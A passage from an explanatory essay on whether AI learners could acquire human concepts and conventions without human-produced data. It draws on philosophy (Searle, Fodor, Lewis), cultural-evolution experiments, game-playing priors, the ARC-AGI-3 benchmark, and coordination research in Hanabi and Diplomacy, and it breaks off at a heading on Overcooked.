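*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post on the theory of natural latents, proposes a wider set of examples than the gases, dogs and trees that the research keeps returning to, including monogamy and consciousness. One reader suggested adding chairs, and doubted that they were a natural concept. Stools, rocking chairs and aircraft seats have little in common physically except that one person can sit on each. A learner that saw only empty rooms might well group stools with small tables. If it also saw people, however, the human category of chairs would help it predict where they would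 sit. The difficulty therefore lies in what the learner can observe, and it largely disappears between the second and third levels in the table at the start.

Watching people helps less when the important property is invisible. Agre and Horswill describe how hospitals keep instruments sterile even though nobody can see sterility. Staff wrap clean tongue depressors in paper, wash their hands, and disinfect surfaces on a schedule whether or not they are dirty. They would continue even if the hospital had no patients for a while. An observer could learn this routine in detail without learning its purpose. The evidence would be infections that appear in some patients days after somebody skips a step, which rarely happens in a good hospital. In general, the better an institution prevents a harm, the less an observer sees of the harm that explains its routines.

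Ownership is also invisible. Agre and Horswill remark that a visitor who sees a record player in someone's house will assume the householder owns it. The assumption is usually right, but a borrowed record player looks the same. Money may be harder still because, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued, the things that serve as money need not share any physical property.

Another problem is that some information depends on a combination of parts and can't be learned from any one of them. In many hallways two switches control one lamp, and flipping either of them changes it. Someone who sees only one switch can't tell from it whether the lamp is on, because that depends on the positions of both. The function of many machines similarly depends on how their parts fit together. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives no guarantee about such information unless it also appears somewhere in redundant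 form. The lamp's state does, since every lit patch of wall shows that the lamp is on, but the contents of a locked computer may not show up anywhere outside it.

Whether a human-made concept is easy or hard to learn thus depends largely on where its traces recur. Here is a rough placement of the examples:

| Concept | Where its traces recur | Lowest level of access that would show them |
|---|---|---|
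| Design of a car model | Any sizeable group of the cars | 2, artifacts seen without people |
| Side of the road | Steering wheels, the layout of junctions, traffic | 2, artifacts seen without people |
| Chair | The places where people sit | 3, people seen acting |
| Sterility | Wrappers, hand-washing and occasional infections | 3 for the routine; the reason may need experiments or the human record |
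| Ownership | Who uses a thing, and who objects when somebody takes it | 3, and more clearly 4, interaction with people |

### Whether the world or the learners produce the match

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form a concept of blue, and a person who has never come across a laptop will have no concept of one. Harwood expects defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to exclude such cases by requiring similar senses and surroundings, so he constructs a game in which these are identical.

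The game is a grid of 36 black or white pixels, and the player moves a cursor around it to flip them. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. If it has plenty of memory, it can store a separate instruction for each pixel and never form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If it has to keep its program short, it will probably use them. A second system, also short of memory, scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle, so it will divide the same grid into rim and middle. Harwood concludes that the hypothesis requires similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, and that so many conditions bring it close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

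Wentworth fully accepted only one of the four conditions, that the systems must share an environment. He replied that systems with different senses have to be more capable before they converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful once their science had advanced far enough. He also agreed that it would count as evidence against him if capable systems with different goals or constraints failed to converge, provided their goals required general-purpose abilities. He expects that a system could manage without natural abstractions, but would need exponentially more computing power or data. For example, simulating a room at the level of quantum physics would predict where a water bottle goes, but would take an absurd amount of computing power.

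This is a strong reply for bottles and other solid objects, since almost any agent in a room has to deal with them. It is weaker for human-made categories. A warehouse robot gains nothing by distinguishing chairs from other obstacles if it never has to predict where people will sit. Another reader's reply to Harwood, which suggests putting both of his systems on the same board, is more useful here. To predict what the second player will do, the first then has to learn about the rim and the middle, although neither affects its own score. A learner that lives among people is in the same position, because people's categories explain their behaviour, and their behaviour affects what the learner can do.

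Harwood partly anticipated this. He notes that people can learn what a honeybee's dance means, but only if they set out to understand bees and study them for years. That is a fair objection to the word "natural" if it implies that a learner will pick up other agents' concepts without trying. The example is still encouraging about whether such concepts can be learned at all, since biologists worked out the dance without any text produced by bees.

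How much data a learner would need is a separate question. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most extreme claim about it in *That Alien Message* (2008), where he wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The pseudonymous blogger titotal replied that a few such frames do not contain enough information to identify the theory, and that much simpler explanations would fit them. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes the apple's fall by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Even a learner that guessed the theory would know next to nothing about human arrangements, because physics doesn't determine most of them. Wentworth's hypothesis doesn't depend on the webcam claim because, as the car parks suggest, a latent is easy to recover only when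 the learner has seen enough examples.

Existing AI models appear to support Wentworth's argument about convergence, but the measurements are in dispute. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes studies in which more powerful models had more similar internal representations than weaker ones. Researchers at MIT have proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models are converging on a shared representation of the world. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge in practice. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a team led by Maria Brbic re-examined what the similarity scores mean and found a more complex picture.

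Even if the scores are sound, the models may agree because they learned from data that people produced. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that models are converging on "the human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories". People wrote the text that these models trained on. They also took the photographs, chose their subjects, and usually put them in the middle of the frame. The models' agreement is therefore poor evidence that they would have reached the same concepts without human data. The same worry applies, less strongly, to models trained on raw video.

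*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, takes a position between Wentworth and Harwood. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately into similar shapes because both animals have to swim fast. The match is real, but it depends on both having a spine, and squid hunt in the same sea with very different bodies. Systems may likewise share a concept because they learned under similar pressures in similar surroundings, and the match may disappear if their design or training changes. One reader replied that the post separates two things that belong together, since wings would not have evolved repeatedly without the physics that makes flight possible.

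The post's own best evidence supports the warning about design. Ordinary image classifiers identify apples as people do, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an image as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could also understand, such as giving a cloud a dark outline so that its white parts resembled snow on a mountain. The closer match with human concepts came from changing how the system processed images.

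The post also predicts that any visiting aliens would understand arithmetic and approximate objects, and that those living at roughly our scale in similar surroundings would understand containers, tools and perhaps markets. It expects them to share our concepts of chairs, money and promises only if they "study Earth or train on human data". The post treats these as a single condition, but they give different levels of access. Aliens that studied Earth through a telescope would have raw observations of people and their artifacts, while aliens that trained on our data could read what a promise is.

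## The view that the human record is needed

Some philosophers and AI researchers give reasons to doubt that a learner could acquire concepts such as money and promises by watching people, without anything people have said or written. The oldest argument concerns whether a physical description of the world contains institutions at all. Others draw on the history of technology and the success of language models.

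### Money and physics

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that sciences such as economics and psychology do not reduce to physics. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Millikan (2021) gives a simple case where reduction works. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. A chemist can replace "baking soda" with NaHCO₃ and "sour" with the presence of hydrogen ions, and derive that carbon dioxide will form. Each term in the cooks' law matches a single term in chemistry.

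Fodor argued that the terms of economics don't match up in this way. His example was Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. If pure and debased silver coins have the same face value, people spend the debased ones and keep the pure ones. The law covers every kind of monetary exchange, and people have paid one another with shell beads, dollar bills and cheques. Physics can describe each of these events, but a physical description of all of them would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". No law of physics is specifically about the things on that list, so a law about money isn't a law of physics.

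This argument is about how one science relates to another, and it doesn't limit what an observer can learn. A learner can group events by what happens before and after them instead of by their physical make-up. Shell beads, dollar bills and cheques, for example, all change hands around the time that somebody leaves with goods. "Predator" has no single physical description either, since it covers spiders, sharks and hawks, yet naturalists worked out predation by observing animals, which leave no written record.

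Fodor also accepted that each individual payment is a physical event. *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) separates two claims that people often confuse: that physics can explain every event the other sciences explain, and that it can explain all their laws. Fodor's example concerns the second claim, about laws.

But it does point to a practical difficulty. A learner that has seen thousands of cash payments has no physical cue that tapping a card is the same sort of event, because the customer hands nothing over. It has to recognise that the tap plays the same part in the transaction, which will take more examples than recognising another coin.

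### Football without the rules

John Searle's football example, from *Speech Acts* (1969), is closer to the question because it concerns observers. Searle distinguishes brute facts, which can exist independently of people and their institutions, from institutional facts, which cannot. In his exchange with Searle, *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), the philosopher Barry Smith gives the Earth's existence as an example of a brute fact and Utah's as an example of an institutional one.

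Searle imagines highly trained observers who describe an American football game using only brute facts. They would find some real regularities, such as players in the same coloured shirts gathering in a rough circle at regular intervals, which Searle calls the law of periodic clustering. The players then form lines that run into each other. A fan would recognise the huddle, the line-up and the play. But however much data the observers collected, Searle argues, they would not have described football, because their account would contain no touchdowns, points or offsides. Those exist only because of constitutive rules, which *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics* (Butchard and D'Amico, 2018) treats as central to his view of what institutions are.

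The observers fail largely because Searle has restricted their vocabulary. His question, as Searle (1995) later put it, was how money and football games can exist in a world of physical particles, not what someone could learn by watching. If the observers could propose hidden variables, they would have plenty of evidence to work with. The side with the ball gets four attempts to move it ten yards. If it succeeds, the count starts again, and if it fails, the other side takes over. An observer who wants to predict when the ball will change sides therefore needs one variable for the number of attempts and another for the distance, which together make up most of the rule. Something like a running score would also help explain why one team takes risks late in the game that the other avoids. As with Dennett's stockbroker, a purely physical description leaves out the useful pattern.

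The observers could still miss that some of these patterns are rules. Teams usually avoid throwing the ball to an opponent and lining up offside, but only lining up offside is against the rules. The penalty that follows it is a clue to the difference. Searle's example can't settle whether such clues are enough, which is a question for experiments on rule inference.

Searle later made a stronger claim, quoted in the 2011 post *Searle on social ontology*, that people create all institutional facts, except language itself, through a kind of speech act called a declaration. For example, a registrar marries a couple by pronouncing them married. According to Tieffenbach, Searle called the claim that institutional facts depend on language "radical".

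Even if he is right, an observer may be able to learn about an institution from its effects, much as a geologist can identify a crater without having seen the impact. People defined Utah's border in words. At Wendover, the casinos stand on the Nevada side, so an observer there could find evidence of a line. But much of the border crosses empty desert, where an observer could not detect it however long they watched.

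An observer cannot learn a fact that exists only in words and that nobody has acted on yet. If a parliament passes a traffic law today that takes effect next year, the law has not yet changed how anyone drives. The contents of a sealed will may affect nobody until its author dies. A learner with a microphone might find out what is in the will by overhearing a conversation about it, if it had learned to understand speech, but it would then be using the human record.

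### Techniques that nobody fully understands

The argument from the history of technology is about how much a single learner would have to rediscover. A good bow depends on many properties that affect one another, and few bowmakers could explain why their design works. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, people arrived at such designs by copying what worked and keeping small improvements over many generations, often without understanding them. A machine starting alone would have to match the results of that trial and error by itself.

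Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on this in 2019. They gave students a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle, since closer weights make it easier to spin, and on whether they are arranged off-centre, which can give it a better start. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their results.

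The wheels got faster along the chain. On their last attempt, the first students averaged 123.6 metres an hour and the fifth averaged 145.7, closing about 70% of the gap to the best possible speed of roughly 154. The students' understanding did not improve. After their attempts, they predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs, and the first students averaged a score of 4.60 and the fifth 4.47.

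In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, and this had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

Critics think the experiment leaves too little room for reasoning. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin points out that the students did not tinker at random and avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Boyd replied that the evidence favours the cultural explanation on balance. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a response to the experiment, calls the design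 elegant but defends the role of reasoning.

The students improved the wheel by looking at earlier wheels and how fast they went, and the written explanations didn't help. This result offers little support for the view that a learner needs the human record. If nobody understands why a technique works, the record can't contain the explanation. A newcomer needs the object and some way of seeing how well it performs, and an observer can get both without reading anything.

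Modelling a technique is also easier than inventing it, because the observer can start from the finished product. For something as simple as the wheel, which has 12⁴, or 20,736, possible arrangements, even trying every one is feasible. A machine could do it in about a week, at around 25 to 30 seconds a run. A real bow has far too many possible designs for that, but its maker has already narrowed them down, so an observer who sees the finished bow doesn't have to search through them all.

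### What language models took from text

The roboticist Sergey Levine has made the best-known version of the argument from machine learning. Language models and video models both learn by prediction, but language models have become much more general. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) considers two explanations for this difference. One is that minds learn by prediction, and language models have come upon the same method. The other is that language models acquired their abilities by copying the results of human thinking, through what he calls "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains".

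Levine thinks copying explains the gap between text and video. People have to work out from experience which features of the world matter, and their writing records what they found. A language model can copy some of the resulting concepts from that writing without finding the learning method that produced them, but a video model can't acquire them this way.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Levine gives the example of a camera pointing out of a window. A model trained to predict the scene could learn about the psychology of pedestrians or about the water and ice in the clouds. It could model the clouds for years without ever getting to the people. A person describing the same scene in a sentence would already have chosen what to mention. Yann LeCun, one of the main advocates of learning from video, said in an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences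 that self-supervised learning had turned out to be much harder from video than from text.

Comparing the two kinds of model isn't entirely fair, because people usually test general ability by asking a system to do something. A model trained only on silent video hasn't learned language, so it can't understand the request and would look less capable even if it understood the scene equally well. Results from video models since Levine's essay are also relevant to the size of the gap.

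Levine himself treats the difficulty as one a learner might overcome. He told Patel that a robot's job gives it a reason to attend to some things and ignore others. Someone who watched various sports for a year and then had to play tennis would have wasted much of that year, unless they knew about the tennis in advance and so knew what to look for. But his own robots still rely on human text, because his company, Physical Intelligence, builds its robot model on a pretrained vision-language model. He describes access to prior knowledge as the main benefit recent AI has brought to robotics.

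His explanation also implies that these concepts can be learned from experience, since people learn them that way. But children learn while adults talk to them, point at things and correct them, so their success is weak evidence that the same method would work without the human record.

### How much familiar meanings are worth

An experiment with a video game gives some idea of how much prior knowledge helps. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a simple game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and enemies, collect a key and reach a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same underlying structure. They recruited 120 people online to play each version, without telling them the goal.

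| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of keys, spikes and other objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Patterned background that hides where a player can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
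| Plain blocks, hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

The pictures helped people guess the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players could no longer use their knowledge that keys open doors, which is the sort of fact about artifacts that a learner without human data would have to discover.

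That loss accounts for only part of the slowdown. Replacing the pictures with plain blocks added about two and a half minutes, and surrounding those blocks with decoys added another three and a half. The decoys made it harder to pick out distinct objects worth investigating. Dubey and colleagues note that babies as young as two months have a basic notion of objects, long before they understand speech. Much of what makes people quick at the game may therefore come from knowledge that nobody told them. Even what they know about keys might come from opening doors rather than from hearing or reading about keys, and the experiment doesn't show which.

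To check that the altered versions weren't simply harder to see, the team also trained a reinforcement learning agent on versions of a smaller game. Hiding the objects' identities did not significantly affect the agent, because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as keys. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its neural network has a built-in tendency to treat matching patterns alike.

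The agent could manage without prior knowledge, but it needed far more practice than people did. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either set. The agent dates from 2018, and newer methods may well need less practice. Familiar meanings can also mislead people. In another small game, people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed hidden rewards along the way. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

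### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests a similar skill in current AI systems. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says the ARC tests should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The player sees grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of available actions. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level. Later levels keep the earlier mechanics and add new ones.

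The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number first-time human players take. According to *VISTA* (2026), a system gets 100% for a level if it matches the human number, up to 115% if it uses fewer actions, and partial credit if it uses more. It gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish, and later levels count for more.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that manages its memory, gives it tools and organises its planning. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* points out that the benchmark doesn't specify any of this. A high score may therefore partly reflect choices people made when building the harness. For example, *VISTA* reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 public games, with each model run through its own developer's coding software. Comparing their scores therefore also compares the two developers'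 software.

A high score would be good evidence that a system trained on text can work out unfamiliar rules by acting, without a description of them. Such a system wouldn't need the human record to cover every human-made environment. But it would already have learned from text about games, goals, tools and how to investigate a problem, so its success wouldn't show how well a system without that background would do.

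Part of the difficulty also seems to be visual and to have little to do with rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, as closely as its designers could manage. In these versions, people no longer used fewer actions than AI systems. This suggests that some of their lead in the original games came from seeing shapes and positions well, which fits Dubey and colleagues' findings about objects.

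Comparing language models with learners that have no text is difficult because the scoring has changed. A preview of ARC-AGI-3 had six games and ranked systems by the number of levels they completed, using the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an agent for that preview which explores a game's possible states systematically, without a language model. The preview's final evaluation allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, which left room for extensive trial and error. Under the current scoring, a system that started from nothing and eventually solved every game could still score very low, because it would have used far more actions than a person. The test measures how quickly a system learns, so a low score wouldn't show that the system could never learn without text.

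### When a saving becomes a necessity

A learner needs the human record for facts that exist only in words, such as the contents of a sealed will. For most other facts about artifacts and institutions, these arguments support the weaker conclusion that the record saves a great deal of observation and practice. Levine describes text as a shortcut, and Dubey's agent finished its game, though slowly.

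A large enough saving can still determine what an observer can learn in practice, because some institutions offer few examples. An observer could watch millions of cars at stop signs, but the United States has held only 60 presidential elections since 1788. In the ten elections from 1988 to 2024, the winner lost the national popular vote twice. An observer who missed those two could easily conclude that the popular vote decides the result. It might get a hint from the states where candidates campaign, but it would need to understand a good deal about elections to see why the candidates' choices mattered. It could learn how electors choose the president from a few sentences of the Constitution.

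## The view that physics plus a small sample of human behaviour is enough

This view is a compromise between the view that experience is enough and the view that the human record is needed. A learner could use real or simulated experience to work out whatever physics and function determine, such as the need to take turns at a junction. If the remaining arbitrary choices, such as which side of the road to drive on, don't amount to much information, the learner could pick them up by watching people for a short time. On the strict reading, it would still need some human-generated data, but perhaps very little.

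Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) made an early version of this argument in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. They wanted to train agents in simulation and then place them in a group that already had its own habits. Their main claim is that combining a few observations of the group with the assumption that its members have settled on some stable way of coordinating works much better than using either alone.

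### Why physics can't choose a side of the road

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such habits in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regular way of behaving is a convention if nearly everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that people would have preferred to follow if everyone else had followed it.

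Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 for passing safely and loses 5 for crashing. The first number in each cell is the first driver's score.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| First driver keeps right | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |

Left-left and right-right are both Nash equilibria, so neither driver can do better by switching alone. If a driver thinks the other will keep left with probability p, keeping left is worth 6p − 5 on average and keeping right is worth 1 − 6p. Left is better whenever p is above one half. In self-play, the random starting weights usually give the agents a slight lean to one side. Keeping to that side is then worth more on average, so the lean grows until all the copies keep to that side.

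Swapping "left" and "right" doesn't change the payoffs, so for every training run that ends with the agent driving on the left, there is an equally likely mirror-image run that ends with it driving on the right. The odds are the same whether the agent will later drive in Britain or in France. More training makes the agent more consistent, but not more likely to choose the local side. Real roads are not perfectly symmetrical, since most drivers are right-handed, but that is equally true in both countries.

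Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same thing in simulated traffic. Ten agents moved around a grid, gaining a point for each goal they reached and losing five for hitting one another. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. The two researchers then gave the learner some observations of the group it was going to join, and had it maximise

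(reward in self-play) + λ Σ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to action a in situation s, the sum covers the observed pairs of situation and action, and λ sets their weight. Twenty observations, two from each agent, were enough to get the learner to drive on the local side of the road. They were far too few to teach it to drive, and an agent trained only to imitate them did poorly. The experiment illustrates the compromise well, although the group was made up of other trained agents rather than people.

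Observation can also teach a learner things that are not arbitrary. In another of their games, each of two agents could gain one point by collecting a plant, or five by reaching a stag at the same moment as the other. Agents trained together by self-play never learned to hunt the stag, because going after it alone earned nothing. After observing agents that did hunt it, the learner often hunted it too, and did better than the self-play agents. People may likewise have found good ways of doing things that a learner would be unlikely to find by itself, so a sample of their behaviour could teach it more than arbitrary choices.

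### Counting what is left open

Counting the arbitrary part in bits is one way to check whether it is small. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

| What people had to settle | Number of options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | 2 | 1 |
| Order of 26 letters on a keyboard | 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶ | About 88 |
| Which of 10,000 word forms goes with which of 10,000 meanings | 10,000! | About 118,000 |

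The last figure is about 15 kilobytes, or roughly 2,500 words of plain English text. By this measure, the arbitrary part is tiny compared with the data language models train on.

But the bit count assumes that the learner already has 10,000 separate meanings to match to words, including "debt" and "Tuesday". Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect a learner to form some of these concepts without language, but the bit count doesn't. The count also leaves out grammar and words with several meanings.

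The count also doesn't measure how easily a learner can obtain the information. A learner can get all 88 bits from one clear photograph of a keyboard, because the letters are visible on the keys. But a photograph of 10,000 printed words supplies none of the 118,000 bits, because the shape of a word doesn't show what it means. The learner has to observe the word in use, as when somebody shouts "stop" and a driver brakes.

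A third experiment by Lerer and Peysakhovich lets us quantify this difference. A speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the goal and can send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so specifying a complete code takes 12.7 bits. An eavesdropper who received only the symbols would soon know which three were in use, which would supply 10.2 of those bits and leave six possible codes. It could not tell which symbol meant which landmark, however long it listened. If it could also see where the listener went, two trips to different landmarks would be enough to identify the code.

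The learners in the experiment had an advantage over anyone watching real people, because each observation of the speaker paired a symbol with the landmark the speaker had in mind. An observer of real people has to infer what they mean from what happens around them. Undeciphered scripts are an extreme case, because the writing survives without the context in which people used it.

Seeing 10,000 words in use would take much longer than the 15 kilobytes suggest. If there were ten things in view that a word could mean each time a learner heard it, two or three hearings in different settings would usually settle the meaning, but rare words seldom come up. Under Zipf's law, a rule of thumb by which the tenth most common word is a tenth as frequent as the most common, the 10,000th word occurs about once in 98,000 words. The learner would therefore need to hear hundreds of thousands of words of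 speech while seeing what people were talking about. Even then, the learner may never see anything that a word like "mortgage" refers to. Overheard speech is also part of the human record, so for language, accepting the compromise means accepting much of the view that the record is needed.

### Short laws and one particular history

The laws of physics are short, but a learner who knew them would still have much to find out. In chess, for example, the rules take only a page or two to write down, but they don't determine which moves two people played in a particular game. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, recording a game of 40 moves a side takes roughly 390 extra bits. The best move in a given position does follow from the rules, so finding it takes no further information, but it may take more computation than is available. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games just to approximate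 the best moves.

Physics allows many keyboard layouts, just as it allows many outcomes of last Tuesday's game, and people happened to adopt the one we use. A computer powerful enough to simulate every history that physics permits would produce every possible layout, but someone would still have to look at a real keyboard to find out which history is ours. A full description of the early universe might narrow this down, but it would be far longer than the 88 bits needed to specify the order of the letters. For facts that the laws of physics do determine, such as whether an arch will stand, a learner can compute the answer instead of observing it.

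History leaves behind much more than conventions, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the arbitrary part is small. In a city with a million telephone lines and seven-digit numbers, the directory contains about 23 million bits, or nearly three megabytes. A short visit would show that people have telephone numbers, but not which number belongs to whom. The same is true of property records. A defender of the compromise could reply that these are the contents of an institution, and that people understand telephones without knowing the directory. This reply works for telephone numbers but less well for law, where the details often make up the institution itself, as with the rules for electing an American president.

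### Hanabi

Card and board games test more directly whether separately trained learners can coordinate. In Hanabi, players cooperate to build a stack of cards in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see the others' cards but not their own, and relies on a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Regular partners can agree to give hints extra meanings, such as "play your newest card".

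In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents by self-play, varying the network design and random starting weights. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with agents from separate training runs (cross-play). In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

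Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, relies on the rules treating all five colours alike. In each training game, the software randomly renames the colours for each agent. Red then can't become a code for "discard", because the partner may see the same card as blue. Formally, training maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over random renamings φ, where J is the expected score and π¹ and π² are the two players' policies.

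The same effect appears in a simpler game, in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match about once in nine attempts. Agents trained by other-play choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one with a different payoff from the rest.

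| Training method in Hanabi | Score with itself | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play, with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents in the last row used no human data, yet they coordinated almost as well with one another as with themselves. This suggests that learners can avoid many arbitrary choices if a designer tells them which features are interchangeable. But other-play works by avoiding arbitrary codes, which isn't always possible. Drivers, for example, have to keep to one side of the road or the other, and no third option stands out that would let them avoid the arbitrary choice.

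Agents that play well with each other may still play poorly with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting weights, so this kind of cross-play poorly predicted its score with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines the same weakness in the test by also pairing other-play agents with different implementation details.

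*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) went further and trained agents that, at the method's first level, use no conventions. In three-player Hanabi they scored 20.52 with themselves and 20.41 in cross-play, so they did almost as well with separately trained partners. With a bot that imitates human players, however, they scored only 13.10, against 12.18 for other-play agents. This is good evidence for the compromise, because the agents had learned what they could from the rules and were still missing something that people put into their hints.

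Researchers are now studying how much human play would supply the missing part. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides only 3,079 human games for training, to encourage methods that need little data, and tests the resulting agents with stand-ins for human players built from a much larger collection of games. Language models seem to avoid the problem. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 with copies of itself and o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored between those averages rather than far below them. This is probably because both models learned from similar human text, though the evidence is preliminary and neither plays very well.

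### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players reveal their orders at the same time and need temporary allies to make progress. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players, averaging 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck. In the full game, where an equal share is 14.3%, one DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA agents from separate training runs couldn't work together either. A single agent from one run scored 7.5% or 3.2% among six from the other, depending on which run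 it came from.

The contrast between the two versions has a mathematical explanation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. A self-taught player therefore doesn't need to know its opponent's habits, which is why AlphaZero could beat people at chess without studying them. That guarantee disappears when players need allies. An order to support another player's attack works only if it matches the attack exactly, and a player used to a different style will often support the wrong attack.

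Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added human play to the same kind of training. They first fitted a policy, τ, to records of human games. During self-play, each agent then maximised

u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ),

where u is its expected score, D measures how far its policy π strays from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This is human-regularized self-play. When the planning procedure has run for long enough, the probability of each action a is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's average score.

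Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. If the two are worth the same, the agent also splits 90 to 10, however small λ is. If B is worth 0.02 more, the agent plays it about 12% of the time when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.001. With a small λ, the agent follows the payoffs wherever they differ noticeably and human habits everywhere else, as the compromise recommends.

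The 2022 team tested the method in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, placing one agent among six people in each game. Two regularized agents averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. The margins of error are around four points, so the regularized agents weren't clearly better than the best people. Three expert players studied the games without knowing which agent was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a regularized agent. DORA's score was still close to an equal share among seven players, so not knowing human conventions handicapped it but didn't make it useless.

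Maintaining the human influence throughout training also mattered. An agent that started from human play and then trained by ordinary self-play drifted away from human habits. It scored 15% against a mixed population of other agents, while the regularized agents scored 28% and 29%.

These results support the claim that human behaviour helps, but not that a small sample is enough. Bakhtin and colleagues set aside about 630 human games to check their predictions, so the set they trained on was probably much larger. For driving, *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a large model pretrained on human driving in place of τ. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* points out that nobody had measured how much human data the method needs, and reports good results from 30 minutes of human driving.

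### Overcooked

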